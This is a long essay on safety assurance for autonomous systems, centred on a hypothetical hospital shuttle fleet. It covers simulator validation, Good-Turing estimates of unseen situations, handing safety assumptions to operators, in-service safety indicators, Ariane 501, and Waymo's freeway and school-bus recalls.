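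Developers increasingly generate test scenes with world models, which learn from video how scenes change and can invent footage that responds to a vehicle's actions. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, to draw on far more video than its own cars had recorded. Engineers can describe a scene in words or convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo's February 2026 announcement describes the results as highly realistic but gives no measurements, and it says long scenes are harder to keep stable. Smaller manufacturers can also try the technique, since NVIDIA (2026) released open models for interactive world simulation in November.

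One of Waymo's simulated examples was a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. Two months later, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Being able to generate a kind of scene therefore does not guarantee that a car will handle it. The accident does not show that the simulation was wrong, because Waymo has not explained how its software did in the simulated flood.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports measurements by the developers of a different simulator. They gave a driving model real camera images and then the simulator's versions of the same images. The positions it planned to reach four seconds later differed by a median of 15 cm, and its decisions to go or stop agreed 99% of the time. These results are good, but the model makes a new plan about every half second, so a 1% disagreement rate would mean roughly one different decision a minute. The check also used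 scenes that had really happened, so it does not show whether an invented scene would unfold as it would in reality.

Outsiders need a model they can run themselves for that. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested two open driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They commanded manoeuvres such as turning or stopping in 400 clips and used separate software to work out what the car in the generated video had done. Vista's video looked more realistic by the usual measures, but its car carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and the 12.5% expected from guessing.

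The generated cars also drifted from their commanded paths. The average error stayed below half a lane width for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. A shuttle takes about five seconds to stop gently from 25 km/h, so neither model could reliably simulate such a stop unless the errors grow more slowly at low speeds. We can infer little about Waymo's model from two older ones, but these results do show that engineers should not choose a simulator by how good its images look.

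Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. At the first, the simulated video only has to look plausible. At the second, the scene must also respond to the vehicle's actions. At the third, the simulator's developers must declare the conditions and length of time for which those responses are valid. At the fourth, engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the vehicle's. At the fifth, simulated results have matched real ones within the declared conditions, and only then would a pass count as evidence of safety. Oefinger and colleagues tested only the first two levels and part of the third. More such checks would help, since only 51 of the 200 papers on world models surveyed in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) list evaluation among their contributions.

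### Covering a list and covering the world

If the shuttles pass tests of all 200 scenarios on a list, the engineers have covered 100% of the list. They could also have reached 100% after testing only 150 scenarios, by deleting the other 50. To find out what share of real-world situations the list covers, they need to observe situations they did not choose.

The most informative kinds of situation are those that have occurred only once. Suppose two shuttles drive 10,000 km and record 2,000 encounters with people, vehicles and objects. The engineers sort these into kinds and find that 30 kinds occurred exactly once.

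Of the 2,000 encounters, 30 are the only one of their kind. Someone who had seen all but one of the encounters would find the remaining one new only if it was among these 30. If the remaining one is chosen at random, the probability of that is 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%. The next encounter should have about the same chance of being new, as long as it comes from the same conditions as the rest.

The same argument works in symbols. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* encounters is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that an encounter is of a kind absent from the *n* − 1 before it. The estimate is therefore

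chance that the next encounter is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all encounters.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

At one encounter every 5 km, the full fleet would have 720 encounters a day. If 1.5% are new, about 11 a day will be of kinds missing from the list. The 30 kinds are now on the list and serve here only to indicate how many others remain. The estimate of 11 is fairly rough. If another 15 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 5 to 16 a day.

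The estimate can also distinguish between Koopman's two imaginary worlds, in which developers record 1,000 surprises during a billion miles. With 100 equally common kinds of surprise, almost none would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be 99%, and both estimates would be accurate.

However, repeated sightings of the same object can make the estimate too low. If a builder leaves a wheelbarrow beside the road for a day and the shuttles pass it 40 times, the engineers should record one encounter, because recording 40 would make a rare object look common.

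### How finely should engineers define a kind?

The engineers could sort the same 2,000 encounters in many ways, with results like these:

| What distinguishes one kind from another | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next encounter is new | New encounters a day across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of person, vehicle or object | 2 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |
| Type and what it is doing | 30 | 1.5% | 11 |
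| Type, action, weather, light and place | 400 | 20% | 144 |
| Every visible detail | 2,000 | 100% | 720 |

None of these answers is wrong, but the first is too coarse to be useful because it treats a porter who pushes a bed and a porter who waves traffic through as the same kind. The last is too fine because no two encounters are identical. A practical rule is to separate two situations if the shuttle should behave differently in them or if its sensors might detect one and not the other. The engineers should define the kinds before they look at the counts. Otherwise, a manufacturer could merge kinds until the estimate looked good enough for release.

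### Blind-spot mass

A kind that occurred once is no longer unseen, but one example is too few to train or test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea by setting a minimum number of examples and estimating how much of real use consists of kinds with fewer. A minimum of one gives the quantity that Good and Turing estimated.

None of their three datasets came from vehicles. The first had 1,674 short recordings of people's movements from wearable sensors, the second had 1,533, and the third had 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. With a minimum of five examples and finely divided kinds, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for the first dataset and the admissions. In the second dataset, the blind-spot mass rose when they divided 14 activities into 44 kinds by adding the sensor's tilt, and rose again when they added the intensity of movement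 to get 78 kinds.

Pal and colleagues measured how much of each sample belongs to kinds with fewer than five examples. For the admissions, this is 261 of 275, or 95%. Although the paper presents its method as a Good-Turing one, they calculated their results by treating each kind's share of the sample as its true probability. A kind that never occurred therefore adds nothing to the 95%. By this method, the shuttles' chance of a new encounter would be 0% instead of 1.5%.

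They take the agreement between wearable sensors and hospital records as a sign that the problem is general, but the result depends on how they divided the data. When they sorted the wearable data by activity alone, even forward and backward falls had 122 recordings each. A model may also handle a kind of case well after one example or none, so a large blind-spot mass is not a failure rate. The method may be most useful for showing engineers where to collect more data. For example, if the shuttles had met plenty of wheelchairs but only three after dark, the engineers could stage more encounters after dark.

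### Tracking surprises before release

The shuttle may handle some new kinds of encounter without a problem. The first peacock on the campus might be new to the engineers, for example, but the shuttle may stop for it just as it would for a dog. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends counting surprises, which it defines as gaps in the requirements or in what the designers knew about the world. An ordinary software bug does not count, because the designers knew what the software should do. Some safety driver takeovers don't count either, so somebody has to investigate each takeover.

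The engineers then track how often surprises occur. If surprises come every hour during testing, they will probably come about as often after release. The hospital's 20 shuttles drive a total of 240 hours a day, so one surprise per 100 hours of driving would mean two or three a day across the fleet. According to the post, the engineers also need evidence that the vehicle usually notices a surprise and responds safely, since the rate will never reach zero.

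Software companies have long fitted curves to falling bug counts to predict how many bugs remain, and engineers can do the same with surprises. Zhao and colleagues warn that these predictions are occasionally badly wrong, especially for very reliable software. Suppose the shuttles' engineers find 12, 8, 5 and 3 surprises in four successive weeks. The number could fall like this just because they drove the same route in the same fine weather and gradually ran out of surprises there. Four weeks of driving in June would also be a poor guide to November, when it is dark by late afternoon and wet leaves cover the road markings. A rising rate might mean that the software has got worse or that the campus has changed.

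### Encounters that nobody recognises as new

All these estimates depend on someone noticing that an encounter is new. If the shuttle's software mistakes a hospital bed for a parked car, the log will record another parked car instead of a new kind of encounter. The list will therefore seem more complete when the software is worse at recognising unfamiliar things.

A person can check this by watching a random sample of the recordings, including the uneventful ones. Suppose a reviewer watches 200 of the 2,000 encounters and finds three that the software put in the wrong category, each of a kind that occurred only once. The whole log then probably contains about 30 such encounters, which would double the estimate from 1.5% to 3%. The reviewer should know the campus, because an engineer might not realise that a man in a high-visibility jacket is there to close the road for the helicopter.

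People can also overlook surprises because nobody was hurt. *Surprise Metrics* attributes this partly to safety culture, since a team learns from near misses and odd but harmless behaviour only if it investigates them. A manager who wants to release the shuttles on time has a reason to call such events normal.

### Rare encounters that do great harm

Even a perfect log would measure how often new kinds occur, but not how much harm they do. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind by its consequences, and in their example a fall counts five times as much as walking. The shuttles' engineers could give a wheelchair on the road more weight than a fallen branch, but they cannot choose a weight for a kind that nobody has seen or imagined.

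The fleet would have about 263,000 encounters a year. If a patient collapses in front of a shuttle once a year, that is 0.0004% of encounters, far too few to affect an estimate of 1.5%. Two shuttles driving for four weeks would have less than a 1% chance of meeting such a patient, so the engineers should put the dummy in the road even if the log looks reassuring.

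## Recording assumptions and handing them to operators

When testing ends, the shuttles' engineers need to tell the hospital which conditions they never tried and find out from it how its porters close a road. Companies that make parts for machines they have never seen face the same problem, and the car and railway industries have procedures for it.

### Parts for an unknown vehicle

A company may have to design a brake controller before it knows which vehicles will use it. The vehicle-electronics standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes how the developer assumes what the vehicle will require of the part and what will surround it, then builds the part to suit those assumptions. The integrator, the company that installs the part, must later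 establish that they hold in its own vehicle.

The developer passes the assumptions on in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines the manual as a description of the constraints on using the part and of the work the integrator must do.

Šljivo and colleagues found that the first edition of ISO 26262 gave no guidance on how to record and check the assumptions systematically. They propose writing them as contracts, in which the part guarantees some behaviour if its surroundings meet stated conditions. A strong contract covers every machine the part is meant for, and a weak contract covers only some. For the brake controller, a strong contract might require a supply of 9 to 16 volts. A weak one might guarantee that the controller can stop a vehicle of up to 4 tonnes within 12 metres from 25 km/h. The maker of a 6-tonne shuttle could still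 use the controller, but would have to work out the shuttle's stopping distance.

The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) requires suppliers to list safety-related application conditions, the rules that users must follow to keep a system safe. Suppliers must also pass on any conditions for the parts inside their products that they have not fulfilled themselves. Each condition therefore passes from supplier to supplier until someone fulfils it or it reaches the railway's operating and maintenance staff.

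The standard separates the safety case for a generic product from the one for a specific application. A second railway may rely on an earlier assessment of the product, but not on another railway's acceptance of a specific installation. By the same rule, a second hospital could reuse the assessment of the shuttles but would need a separate assessment for its own campus. BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026) replaces the 2018 edition and keeps separate clauses for generic and specific safety cases.

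### Five steps for each assumption

Engineers can handle each assumption in five steps:

1. State it precisely enough that someone could find it false. "The site is suitable" is too vague, but "no road on the route is steeper than 8%" is not.
2. Justify it by recording the reason and the evidence.
3. Give it an owner, someone who would notice if it stopped being true.
4. Confirm it at the real site before use, and again after any relevant change.
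5. Say what the system and the people around it will do if it fails.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

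The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions, and they protected four. They left this one and two others unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that each had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. That was true of this value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value grew in proportion, even a fourfold margin would have been too small.

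The conversion failed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running the same software, did the same less than a tenth of a second later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The board found no direct reference in the source code to the engineers' reason for leaving the value unprotected. The board thought the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It was also unclear who owned the decision, because partners at several contractual levels had made it jointly. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the unit with a software model. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the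 problem.

The engineers had completed the fifth step, but for the wrong kind of failure. Their specification required a unit to shut down after any software error so that the backup could take over. This works for a random hardware fault, but a design error affects both units. Engineers should therefore check whether the planned response relies on the assumption that has failed.

The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. If a declaration had listed a maximum horizontal velocity, someone could have compared it with the new flight path. Someone would still have had to be assigned that comparison, so the board also recommended including flight-path data in specifications and searching the flight software for implicit assumptions. ispace's lunar lander later failed because nobody made a similar comparison.

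### A questionnaire and a walk

The shuttles' manufacturer can begin with a site questionnaire. Asking "Which roads closed in the past year, why, and who closed them?" is more likely to reveal the 150 helicopter landings than asking "Are there any unusual hazards on the route?" People who work at the site are likely to answer no to the second question, because a weekly event does not seem unusual to them.

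The engineers should then walk the route with a porter and a nurse. A two-hour walk has only about an 8% chance of overlapping with a closure, so they would be unlikely to learn about the landings just by watching, but the porter can explain how the barrier works when they reach it. Suppose the helicopter desk radios the porters five minutes before a landing, and nobody tells the shuttles' control room. The ODD excludes closed roads, so the shuttles would be relying on a message to the control room that nobody had arranged to send.

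The manufacturer and the hospital might record the assumption like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | The porters tell the control room about every closure before they lower the barrier |
| Justify | The porters already receive a radio call five minutes before each landing |
| Owner | The head porter |
| Confirm | Rehearse a closure before service begins, and again if the landing procedure changes |
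| If it fails | The shuttle stops at the barrier and asks the control room for help |

If the porters forget one call in 50, the shuttles will treat a closed road as open three times a year. If the shuttles also miss one lowered barrier in 100, both safeguards will fail together about once in 33 years, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because a porter dealing with an emergency might forget both to call and to lower the barrier.

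One successful rehearsal shows only that the procedure can work. The hospital would need about 150 closures without a missed call, a year's worth, to show with 95% confidence that porters forget no more than one call in 50. Someone must therefore keep checking the assumption in service, using what engineers call a safety performance indicator.

### Assumptions and doubts in the safety case

Each assumption belongs in the safety case next to the claim that relies on it. The claim that shuttles stay off closed roads relies on the control room marking each closure and the shuttles avoiding marked roads. Test results support the claim that the shuttles avoid marked roads, but the marking depends on the head porter.

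UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what such a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, people other than drivers, and the product's whole life cycle. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the standard now covers driverless lorries too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the standard also provides long lists of prompts to remind developers of exceptional conditions they might otherwise overlook.

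The standard requires an independent assessor, who mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor may work for the developer. The assessment report covers how well the developer followed the standard, but not the contents of the safety case. A hospital could therefore receive a favourable report without learning that the shuttles rely on its porters, so it should ask for the assumptions separately.

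Reviewers can test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if true. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that assumptions left implicit can create false confidence. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues found that some published defeaters were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a card for each defeater, with fields for its source, the assumptions behind it, what triggers it, how engineers will reduce it and what risk remains.

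The main example is a drone that must detect other aircraft while flying out of its pilot's sight. The safety case treats the drone's several sensors as backups for one another. But in glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card traces this to an assumption that sensor noise is the same everywhere. The proposed fix is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

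That remedy addresses glare but not partial cloud, which the same card lists as a trigger. A reviewer can spot the mismatch quickly because the card puts the two entries together. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how other people use the cards, and they admit that a team could fill the cards with trivial doubts to make a safety case look well tested.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

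No set of cards removes every doubt, so somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would partly fill this gap for driverless lorries. According to UL Standards & Engagement, manufacturers would need a safety case showing that their lorries are at least as safe as those without automated driving.

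UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Suppose the shuttles have 50 hazards, each expected to injure one person per 100 million km. Each risk is a tenth of the agreed limit of one injury per 10 million km, but together the hazards would be expected to injure one person per 2 million km, five times the limit, so whoever accepts the risk needs to see the total.

On railways, the organisation accountable for running the system sets the tolerable rate for each hazard. Before handover, it receives the safety case and an independent assessment, and then accepts the system. The hospital could do the same, since it can weigh the shuttles against the risk of patients walking. But it can accept only risks it knows about, so the manufacturer should sign a statement of what it did not test. The hospital's acceptance is not consent from the patients, who bear most of the risk.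 Publishing the total and the main assumptions would at least let them object.

### Commanders and weapons

Military commanders may know an area well but not know what tests a weapon has been through. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and that they should have been much tighter given the known threat from Iraq. It also found other causes, including a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment.

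US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing, and training that teaches commanders and operators a weapon's limits. An autonomous weapon must keep to a time and area consistent with their intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A variant of an approved weapon needs fresh approval if changes to its mission or environment make it fundamentally different, a kind of rule that the Ariane 5 programme lacked.

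In *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data developers use to build and check autonomous systems. Suppose testers have tried a drone only on lorries in a desert. A commander in farmland knows that local tractors tow long metal pipes, but has no reason to mention it unless someone explains what the tests covered.

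Secrecy makes this handover harder than the hospital's. An enemy who obtained the list of assumptions would know how to defeat the weapon, so armed forces have a reason to restrict access to the list. Commanders still need a short version they can compare with the conditions they face.

### Models that control many kinds of robot

Some companies now train general-purpose models that control robots from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The developer may not know what robot a model will control or where that robot will work. When Physical Intelligence published its π0 model in 2025, it explained that it had developed the model for its own robots and warned that the model "may or may not work for you". The warning is honest, but nobody could use it as an application condition, because no result would contradict it.

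In January 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that it would put Google DeepMind's models into its humanoid robot, Atlas. Hyundai, Boston Dynamics' majority owner, plans to use Atlas in a car factory from 2028. Google DeepMind knows the model, Boston Dynamics knows the robot's body, and Hyundai knows the factory. They can ask one another questions, whereas someone who downloads an open model may have nobody to ask.

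Suppose the shuttles' manufacturer uses such a model to control an arm that straps in wheelchairs. The model's developer cannot promise much about an arm it has never seen, so the manufacturer should treat the combination as a new system and test it. The manufacturer can also limit the arm's force and speed with a simple controller that the model cannot override. These limits would make a collision with a patient less harmful, but they would not stop the arm from fastening a strap over a drip line, a danger that a nurse would have to point out.

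### Do long lists shift the blame?

A manufacturer could have the hospital sign a list of 400 conditions and then blame it for any accident. If the hospital met each condition on 99.9% of days, independently of the others, it would still break at least one on about a third of days. After almost any accident, the manufacturer could search the list for a broken condition. A list like this would push responsibility onto the operator, not back onto designers as Héder expected.

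The usual reply is that the shuttles depend on these conditions whether or not anyone writes them down. Ariane 5's engineers would have been better off with a list of such conditions. This justifies telling the operator about an assumption, but it does not make the operator responsible for it.

The manufacturer should remain responsible for every condition that the shuttle can check itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that an autonomous system must by default enforce its own operating limits, because no driver is there to do it. The shuttle can measure rain and refuse to leave the mapped area, so the hospital should not have to guarantee either condition. The hospital should be responsible only for conditions that its staff can both observe and control, such as the call from the porters. If it had 20 of these and met them equally reliably, it would break one on about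 2% of days.

The hospital also needs to see the list before it buys the shuttles, while it can still refuse a condition. If it refuses to have staff keep every road free of wet leaves all autumn, for example, the manufacturer would have to improve the shuttles or stop them from running on leaf-covered roads.

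## Checking the assumptions in service and correcting the system

Once the shuttles are carrying patients, the hospital and the manufacturer can check whether their recorded assumptions are true. A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service that shows whether one of these assumptions still holds, and it is useful only if somebody is required to act on it.

### From an assumption to an alarm

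Engineers turn an assumption into an indicator by choosing a sign they can measure, setting a threshold, and naming who must act and how quickly. Suppose the safety case assumes that the shuttles enter closed roads at most once per 100,000 km. This limit is much higher than the estimate of one entry in 33 years for helicopter landings because it covers every closure on the campus, including lanes that contractors cone off for an hour without telling anyone.

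| Part of the indicator | Entry for the shuttles |
|---|---|
| Sign | Entries per month, found by comparing the shuttles' recorded positions with the hospital's log of closures |
| Threshold | Four entries in a month |
| Who acts | The control room manager, then the manufacturer's safety engineer |
| How fast | The manager takes the shuttles off the affected road within an hour, and the engineer explains the cause within a week |

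The fleet drives 108,000 km in a 30-day month, so at the assumed rate it would enter closed roads 1.08 times on average. If entries follow a Poisson process, the probability of exactly *k* entries is *e*⁻¹·⁰⁸ × 1.08ᵏ / *k*!. The probabilities of zero to three entries add up to 97.6%, so four or more would occur in about 2.4% of months. After a month with four or more entries, the engineers should review the assumed rate. As with the road tests, such a result would not mean that the assumption has a 97.6% chance of being false.

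A fleet exactly at the limit would still have about a 26% chance of setting off this alarm at least once a year. With 20 indicators like it, the engineers would investigate about six false alarms a year and might stop taking them seriously. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but allows real problems to last longer:

| Entries in a month that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of an alarm in any month if entries have tripled |
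|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 63% |
| 4 | 26% | 41% |
| 5 | 6% | 23% |

With a threshold of four, a fleet that entered closed roads three times as often as assumed would set off the alarm after about two and a half months on average. That is too slow for the worst cases. If a shuttle drives towards a landing helicopter, the manager should act after one entry, whatever the monthly count.

It would be better still to have a warning before a shuttle enters a closed road, so the hospital could count the porters' missed calls instead. If porters forget at most one call in 50 and there are 12 or 13 landings a month, the chance of two missed calls in the same month is only about 2.5%.

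An indicator also fails if nobody notices the events it should count. In Austin, Texas, school bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing their stopped buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the school district discovered the violations when an incident in Atlanta prompted it to review video from cameras on the buses. Likewise, a shuttle that does not recognise a closure will not log that it has entered it, so the count has to use the hospital's records as well as the shuttles'.

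### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It eventually offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

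According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the first recorded incidents happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems.

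Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave more weight to avoiding them relative to other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

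*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a second recall notice, which lists eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

Rivers reports that, the day after those entries, a Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing all the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The restriction will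 last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

By 17 November Waymo had also stopped its freeway service in the other states. Two days later it filed the second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it removed all freeways from the service, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Claims Journal reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events that led to this recall.

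### Why the freeway fixes did not last

Waymo's response to the April events depended on knowing where the closures were. This helps with announced roadworks, but it does not improve a car's ability to interpret a line of cones. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June, groups the construction zones with the flooded roads and the school buses as cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. Koopman concludes that operating restrictions are hard to get right because a company cannot track every hazard in real time.

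The autumn events strengthen Koopman's argument. However, he drew it from three fixes that failed, and successful quick fixes rarely make the news, so these cases do not show how often Waymo's fixes fail. Koopman also thinks Waymo should have begun an urgent review after the single event of 11 April. This seems right, even though one event is little evidence of a rate. People may be standing in a closed lane, and eight days later five more cars made the same mistake.

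It also takes time to find out whether a fix has worked. Eight entries in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. If entries were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would need about 14 days without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 139 days to show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. The update of 6 November lasted three days. Waiting for this evidence in ordinary service would expose road workers to any remaining fault, so it is better to stage closures on a track first, using cone layouts that the engineers who wrote the fix have not seen.

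Entries are not independent, either. The 13 that Waymo listed in the first recall happened on only three days, presumably because several cars with the same software came to the same roadworks. Similarly, if four shuttles entered one badly marked road in an afternoon, the hospital's indicator would count a single failure four times. The engineers should therefore also count the closures that at least one shuttle entered.

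Excluding all freeways from the service is much easier to enforce than avoiding closed lanes, since a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. But it makes some journeys longer and moves them onto streets with more pedestrians and cyclists. It also stops Waymo from learning how its cars handle freeways without a driver. The company plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, which only partly replaces that experience.

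Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The autumn entries caused no crashes, so they did not affect that figure, and anyone monitoring only crashes would have missed them. Cars that are much safer than human drivers on average can still endanger people working in a closed lane, but 11 entries without an injury are not evidence that the average is wrong.

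### School buses and the update that caused the defect

Some Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses because of features meant to avoid holding up buses. These features had been in the software for some time without causing this. Waymo told NHTSA that the trouble began with an update in August 2025, which introduced a new way of predicting other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way.

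Waymo's monitoring caught the problem fairly quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, soon after Waymo deployed the release widely. In October its engineers investigated why more cars were passing stopped buses and found the cause. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and no collisions had occurred by then.

The violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email by an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025), reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 by 24 November. According to Government Technology, five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the fix, but that cannot explain the violations in January, when the district's total reached 24, according to School Transportation News. The NTSB is investigating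 two of the January incidents, one involving a bus on a special-needs route.

The district tried to help Waymo train its cars. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, covering various light patterns and conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company said its performance had improved materially since its software update. But Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

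Nobody has explained publicly why this data did not prevent the January violations. It may have addressed the wrong part of the problem. Recordings of flashing lights help a car recognise a stopped bus, but the cars in the recall had recognised the bus and then decided to move, and data on how buses look would do little to correct that decision.

*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA's November 2026 investigation of the fix covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the known incidents came after the fix, but violations may have become less frequent. Waymo completed the fix only about nine weeks after widely deploying the faulty release, and almost a year had passed since the fix. If 40% of the incidents fell in those nine weeks and 60% in the next 50, the weekly rate would have dropped by nearly three quarters.

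Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public cannot see the total count, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Citations are a poor indicator because somebody has to witness and report the violation, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. Violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus would be more informative, especially if school districts checked the figures against their own cameras.

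### Restrict, patch, retrain, add people or withdraw?

Suppose the shuttles reach the threshold of four entries into closed roads. The manufacturer and the hospital could respond in several ways:

| Response | What they would do | How they would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Keep shuttles off any road with building work that day | Compare the list of restricted roads with every closure that occurred | Contractors may not announce a closure |
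| Patch | Make shuttles stop at any line of cones | Replay the four entries, stage new layouts and repeat all the older tests | The change may break something else |
| Retrain | Add recordings of closures to the training data | Test on closures they kept out of the training data, then repeat the older tests | The software may learn only the layouts in the recordings |
| Add people | Put attendants back on the shuttles | Stage closures without warning and count how many the attendants catch | Attention fades when little happens |
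| Withdraw | Suspend the service | Confirm that the shuttles are parked | Patients have to walk or take a minibus |

Some responses take much longer to verify than others. The hospital can confirm within minutes that it has suspended the service. Showing with 95% confidence that a patch or retraining has brought entries below one per 100,000 km would take 83 days, because the fleet would have to drive 300,000 km without an entry.

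It is therefore sensible to restrict or withdraw the shuttles on the first day, which gives the engineers time to find the cause. The manufacturer can then patch or retrain the software and test it with staged closures. When the shuttles return to the affected roads, attendants could ride along for the 83 days. If an attendant has to press the stop button at a closure, the engineers should count that as an entry unless they can show the shuttle would have stopped anyway.

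Waymo's August release is a good reason to repeat the older tests, even though this is tedious and engineers in a hurry may want to skip it. After that release, a feature meant to help buses became a danger to the children getting off them.

### What companies must report

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Crash reports alone would not have revealed the autumn entries into closed lanes. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also file a recall report, and NHTSA reminded Waymo during the flood recall that it must amend the report once it has a remedy. The duty to file depends on the company first deciding that it has a defect. In the construction-zone case, 58 days passed between the first listed event and that decision. NHTSA can also open an investigation itself, as it did over the school buses in October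 2025. It knew of one incident, but reasoned that there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

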